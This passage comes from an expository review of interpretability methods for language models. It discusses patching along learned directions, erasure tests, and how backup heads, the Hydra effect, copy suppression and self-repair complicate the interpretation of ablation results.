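Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had argued that a 46.7% reduction is large for a single component, since several such components together would reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues' stronger criticism is that the fact-editing experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts, so the direction might not work on any others. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote their reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the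 paper they criticized (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Whatever we call this effect, the 46.7% can't be the MLP's usual contribution, because copying the whole MLP's activity between these sentences doesn't push the model towards the other name. One could instead describe the MLP as containing two signals about name order that cancel, like the two position inputs in the tiny language model, with the patch changing only one of them. Even then, their combined effect in a normal run is close to zero.

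### Searches that reward larger effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make patching the whole activation vector the standard of comparison for any learned direction. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activation vectors, and let g be the gradient, which says how strongly the output responds to each activation. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

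(g·d)(d·Δ)

If we add this up over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get g·Δ, the effect of patching the whole vector. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that one direction can have is

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖)

which it reaches when it lies halfway between g and Δ. In the copying network, g is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4). Patching the whole vector raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, but the best single direction raises it by 8.3, to 9.3. If g and Δ are perpendicular, patching the whole vector does nothing, while the halfway direction still has an effect. That is the illusion in its purest form.

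DAS is usually trained to raise the probability of the other input's answer, which favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the final vector, the learned direction had a larger effect than switching the entire input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input, the learned direction's effect was typically within 3% of that effect.

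They also patched individual positions inside six smaller models. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the input. Much of the direction's extra effect came from changes in where later heads attended. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of this extra effect but only 10% of the whole vector's effect.

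Two simpler directions did not have this problem. In total across the sites, patching along the difference between average activations had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole vector, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The difference of averages is a pattern and the gradient acts as the later layers' filter, so either gives roughly the right size of effect, but a mixture of the two exaggerates it.

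An exaggerated effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the residual direction in GPT-2 that passed the other tests also had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% compared with 123.6%). They recommend reporting the whole vector's effect beside the learned direction's and not counting the excess as further evidence that the network uses the site.

### When an edit is evidence about normal use

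If pushing an activation along a decoded direction changes the output, that shows only that the output can respond to the direction. For evidence that the network normally uses it, the edit should reproduce a change that occurs in the network when the input changes. Patching in the whole activation vector from another input comes closest to this, but it can't show which property in the vector mattered unless the two inputs differ only in that property. A patch along one direction is more specific, and it's good evidence if its effect is no larger than the whole vector's, it still works on new examples, and it changes the answer in the expected way.

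Erasing a direction can also provide good evidence if the researcher chooses it without looking at its effect on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, using Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from that of text tokens and erased the resulting direction while the model worked on text alone. The model's accuracy at following written directions fell by 27.6 points, and its accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6.

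None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the tasks, and neither did directions chosen to remove as much of the activation, so the size of the edit does not explain the result. The same erasure in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered performance by just 2 points. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer by searching for the strongest effect, so 27.6 points is probably somewhat too high. The experiment shows that the model used something along this direction for navigation, but not exactly what it used.

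Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images, Zhang and colleagues could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but erasing directions there damaged other abilities too. They conclude that this pathway doesn't contain the direction that drives spatial reasoning, but a more cautious conclusion is that the erasures weren't selective enough to show whether it does.

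If erasing a property has no effect on the model's behavior, that is evidence against use only if the erasure removed all the information about the property, at a point before the components that might read it. The evidence is stronger if the same method does have an effect when it erases something the model certainly needs. The test with bracket types suggests that we can't take this for granted. Even then, redundancy can hide the model's use of the information.

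## Redundancy, backup components and self-repair

Suppose part of a network computes

y = max(a, b)

where a and b are both 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. After a plural subject, setting a to 0 leaves y at 1, and so does setting b to 0. Setting both to 0 brings y down to 0. This is worry 6, that redundancy can hide use from lesions: ablating one component at a time shows no effect, although y depends on nothing but number.

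Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that such redundancy is very common in neural networks, which engineers can often prune without losing much performance. It argues that this redundancy undermines any method that intervenes on one component at a time.

### Three cases that look alike

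Removing a component can have little effect for at least three reasons. Suppose s is 1 after a plural subject, and the first component's output, a, equals s.

- Copies: a second component also outputs s, and y = max(a, b).
- Backup: a later component stays silent unless a is missing, so y = a + max(0, s − a).
- Correction: a later component takes back part of what the first one wrote, so y = a − 0.7a.

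This is what ablation would show after a plural subject:

| Case | Intact | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correction | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical, so these ablations can't distinguish an active copy from a silent backup. You can tell them apart by recording from the intact network, where the copy's activity is 1 and the backup's is 0.

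The third case comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024). The first component adds 1 to the output, and the later component normally subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes that subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.3. Someone who compared the 1 with the 0.3 might think that the network had repaired itself, even though nothing has taken over the first component's job.

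### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the first well-documented example while tracing how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about John, Mary and the drink (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Three "name mover" heads attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

The researchers removed all three heads at once by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to copy but keeps the fact that the head is copying a name. The lead fell by only 5%. When they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, they found new ones and named the top eight "backup name movers".

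Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two copied John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later found that the eight together contributed 0.57 logits to the right name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The group therefore partly duplicated the name movers' work and partly served as a reserve. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

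Wang and colleagues suspected that backup components arise because GPT-2 was trained with dropout. This method randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport a person played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

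The researchers compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

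A second response was closer to the correction case. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

This shows that the effect can occur without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that it disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour the same kind of robustness.

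### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had also found two heads that lowered the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of them does, partly from its weights. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war".

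The researchers tested both steps on the head's matrices. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. For 95.7%, a query made from the token's unembedding row attended most to that token. The researchers then removed everything the head does except these two steps, which accounted for 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

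This partly explains why removing the name movers from GPT-2 does less damage than expected. If the name movers stop promoting Mary, the suppressing heads have less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change in the direct effects of all later heads.

Judging by the weights, the backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover is copying it, so they attend to it more when the name mover is removed. The name movers write the name's unembedding direction, but most of the backup heads responded much as before when the researchers removed that direction from their input. Those heads must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

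### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether the effect occurs outside such narrow tasks. They ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of its training text and calculated

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablation reduces this to 0. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

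Many heads in the later layers of several families of models showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the researchers doubted it had a single explanation. For some tokens, removing a head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of the repair involved no later head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual-stream vector, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains. If S is the scaling divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds,

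change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 10 and S/S′ = 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in length has produced 0.19 of apparent repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They had to cut off values below 0% and above 100% to get this figure, and they treat it as a rough guide.

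Part of the remaining self-repair came from a few neurons that had been opposing the head. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons helped depended on the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess. In their account, the first head able to do a job does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. In support of this, GPT-2's backup heads begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. But heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences did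 not seem to have replacements, so the idea can't apply to every head.

### Larger and newer models

Two studies from late 2026 change this picture. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was present all along. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these key neurons gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much other units contributed to the right answer:

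contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the key neurons are halfway between the two values and −1 when they are fully switched. Of the 81 units tested, 68 followed a reliable slope, whereas a backup that came on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. For 52 of the 68 units, γ was negative. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed.

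The formula also makes a backup hard to distinguish from a correction. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 when λ is 0, as a silent backup would, but its contribution falls linearly as λ rises, like that of a unit that opposes the signal from the start.

The researchers studied only one task. They selected units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so their sample may contain a higher proportion of opposing units than the whole model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. Unlike deleting a head, switching a neuron to its opposite value does not necessarily shorten the final vector.

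Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, examined how self-repair changes with size. They used the sentences about two names and split the loss exactly:

loss in output = contribution removed − weaker suppression − backup response − normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, retrieval heads serve the same function as name movers. Removing the ten most important ones triggered 0.97 logits of self-repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, leaving 0.14 for normalisation.

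They then removed similar contributions from six Pythia models. To see how much the responses mattered, they repeated the ablation while holding other heads at their normal outputs. The figures are logits, and a negative loss means that the right name's lead grew:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
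| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models lost nothing, while the three larger ones lost between 54% and 68% of what the researchers removed. This is partly because the larger models had less suppression to release. The suppressing heads reduced the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and correct this later, and that large models overshoot less.

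Larger models still have backups. Holding them fixed in the 12-billion-parameter model raised the loss by 0.30 logits. But in that model, 34 heads were needed to cover 90% of the helpful response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model, so searching for a single replacement would miss most of the response.

There isn't yet enough evidence to conclude that redundancy matters less in large models generally. McGrath and colleagues saw about 70% restored in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they removed whole layers and tested factual recall. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second model family, OPT, but again only on sentences about names.

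### Remedies and their flaws

**Holding later components fixed** prevents compensation and so recovers a component's direct effect. In the correction case, keeping the second component at −0.7 while removing the first takes the output from 0.3 to −0.7, a loss of 1. But no text would put the network in that state. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, holding the other heads fixed turned the removal of 0.89 logits into a loss of 1.77. Researchers who froze everything downstream would also miss components that affect the output only through later ones, such as the inhibition heads in GPT-2.

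**Ablating groups.** Removing both copies in the first example reveals their effect, but a researcher has to know which components belong together, and there are usually too many groups to test them all. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their proposed circuit and the full model, then compared the two. They agreed well when the heads were random groups or whole classes, but a search for the worst case found groups for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original lead.

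Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from heads that researchers already know about. They remove those heads, then ablate every other head in turn and measure how much its effect has grown:

growth = (effect with the known heads gone) − (effect in the intact model)

Ranking heads by growth identified GPT-2's documented backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing, when the ranking started from three wrong heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on having the right starting set. In twelve tests that also covered other kinds of heads, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12.

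Removing a larger group also disturbs the network more, which could cause responses unrelated to the lost information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controlled for this in a vision model by comparing each ablation with a meaningless disturbance of the same size. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

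In four image classifiers, *Much Easier Said Than Done* found only a weak relationship between the units that probes select and the units that matter when researchers remove them in groups. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity better predicted which units mattered. Redundancy may therefore be only part of the reason that removing highly selective units often has little effect.

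A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which components can be added to an empty network. For max(a, b) with both inputs at 1, a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5, and so is b's. This is better than the score of 0 that each gets when it alone is removed. But a silent backup also gets 0.5, although it contributes nothing in the intact network. In practice, researchers can also test only a sample of the subsets of components, and most subsets leave the model too damaged for researchers to learn much about its normal operation.

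Replacing a neuron's activity with zero can be misleading. Suppose the activity is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 0 gives a stronger sign of falsehood than any false statement produces, instead of erasing the distinction. On the scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, zeroing the neuron moves a true statement from λ = 1 to λ = −2, while using the average value of 2 moves it to λ = 0. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or else freezing the normalisation factor.

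*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model least, because any further harm from another value comes from misleading the network. The paper acknowledges that even the best constant may still mislead it a little. A good replacement value also doesn't address redundancy. In the first example, y stays at 1 when we replace a with any number between 0 and 1.

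Gong and colleagues prove that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same derivative and the same ablation effect in the intact model. A neuroscientist who recorded only normal activity would therefore have no reason to suspect the backup. Its weights can still differ from those of the irrelevant component. Before damaging anything, a researcher with access to all the weights can look for later components that read the same direction as the known one, or that read what the known one writes. McDougall and colleagues' comparison of name movers with backup heads is an example.

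The weights can narrow the search for backup components but can't complete it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the match between what the key neurons write and what a later unit reads predicted how strongly the unit would respond, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It didn't predict whether the unit would oppose or reinforce the signal. Whether a reader takes over also depends on what else is active in a given text, as does the combined effect of the many weak readers the search will return. A second copy of the information may also lie along a different direction, which a search for readers of the first direction would miss. Finding that direction requires activations from labelled examples.

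### Heads that were necessary but did not carry the operation

Even when ablation does damage a model, the damage may not reveal what the component contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put attention heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through four tests:

1. Does removing the head damage one kind of task more than others?
2. Can a probe decode the task from the head's activity?
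3. After the head has been removed, does restoring its normal activity on the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does moving its activity into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original one?

The tasks involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. Restoring the most important head's activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it.

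Quirke then moved that head's activity from a problem about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but activity from a problem with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score more, by 1.338. The head therefore seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Seven other heads or sets of heads also passed the third test but failed the fourth.

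Redundancy might explain some of these failures, because the target prompt still contains an instruction to subtract, which other heads can read. Quirke's positive controls are consistent with this. A function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar edit did override the instruction in one of three training runs. In the other two, the model had not formed a compact signal that could be used for the edit.

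Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable signal for the operation. The full transfer test covered only attention heads, in about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task. The results still show that a head can pass the first three tests even when there is no evidence that it represents the operation.

### What an ablation result supports

If removing a component doesn't change the model's output on a set of texts, the output on those texts doesn't depend on that component alone, given the replacement value. The model may still use the information in the component. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change that information everywhere at once. In the first example, changing the subject from plural to singular sets both a and b to 0, and y changes with them. Patching the whole residual stream at every relevant position changes every copy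 available to a later layer, though it may change other information too.

A null result is more useful alongside the component's direct effect. If the total and direct effects are both near zero, the component probably does little on those texts, unless several of its indirect effects cancel. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, changes downstream have offset it. In a transformer, the researcher can identify those changes, because the difference between the two effects is the sum of the changes in later components' contributions and in normalisation.

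When ablating a component does cause damage, either the network needed something the component supplied or the replacement value disrupted the network. Repeating the test with a different replacement helps to separate these explanations. The size of the damage is a poor basis for ranking components. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it causes a drop of 0.2, while another has a direct effect of 0.3 and removing it causes a drop of 0.3. The first head contributes more in the intact model, but removing the second does more damage.

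Whether a silent backup uses information depends on the sense of "use". The backup reads the information and has a potential effect on the output, but it has no actual effect on ordinary text until another component fails. With two active copies, the information has an actual effect even though removing either copy alone makes no difference.
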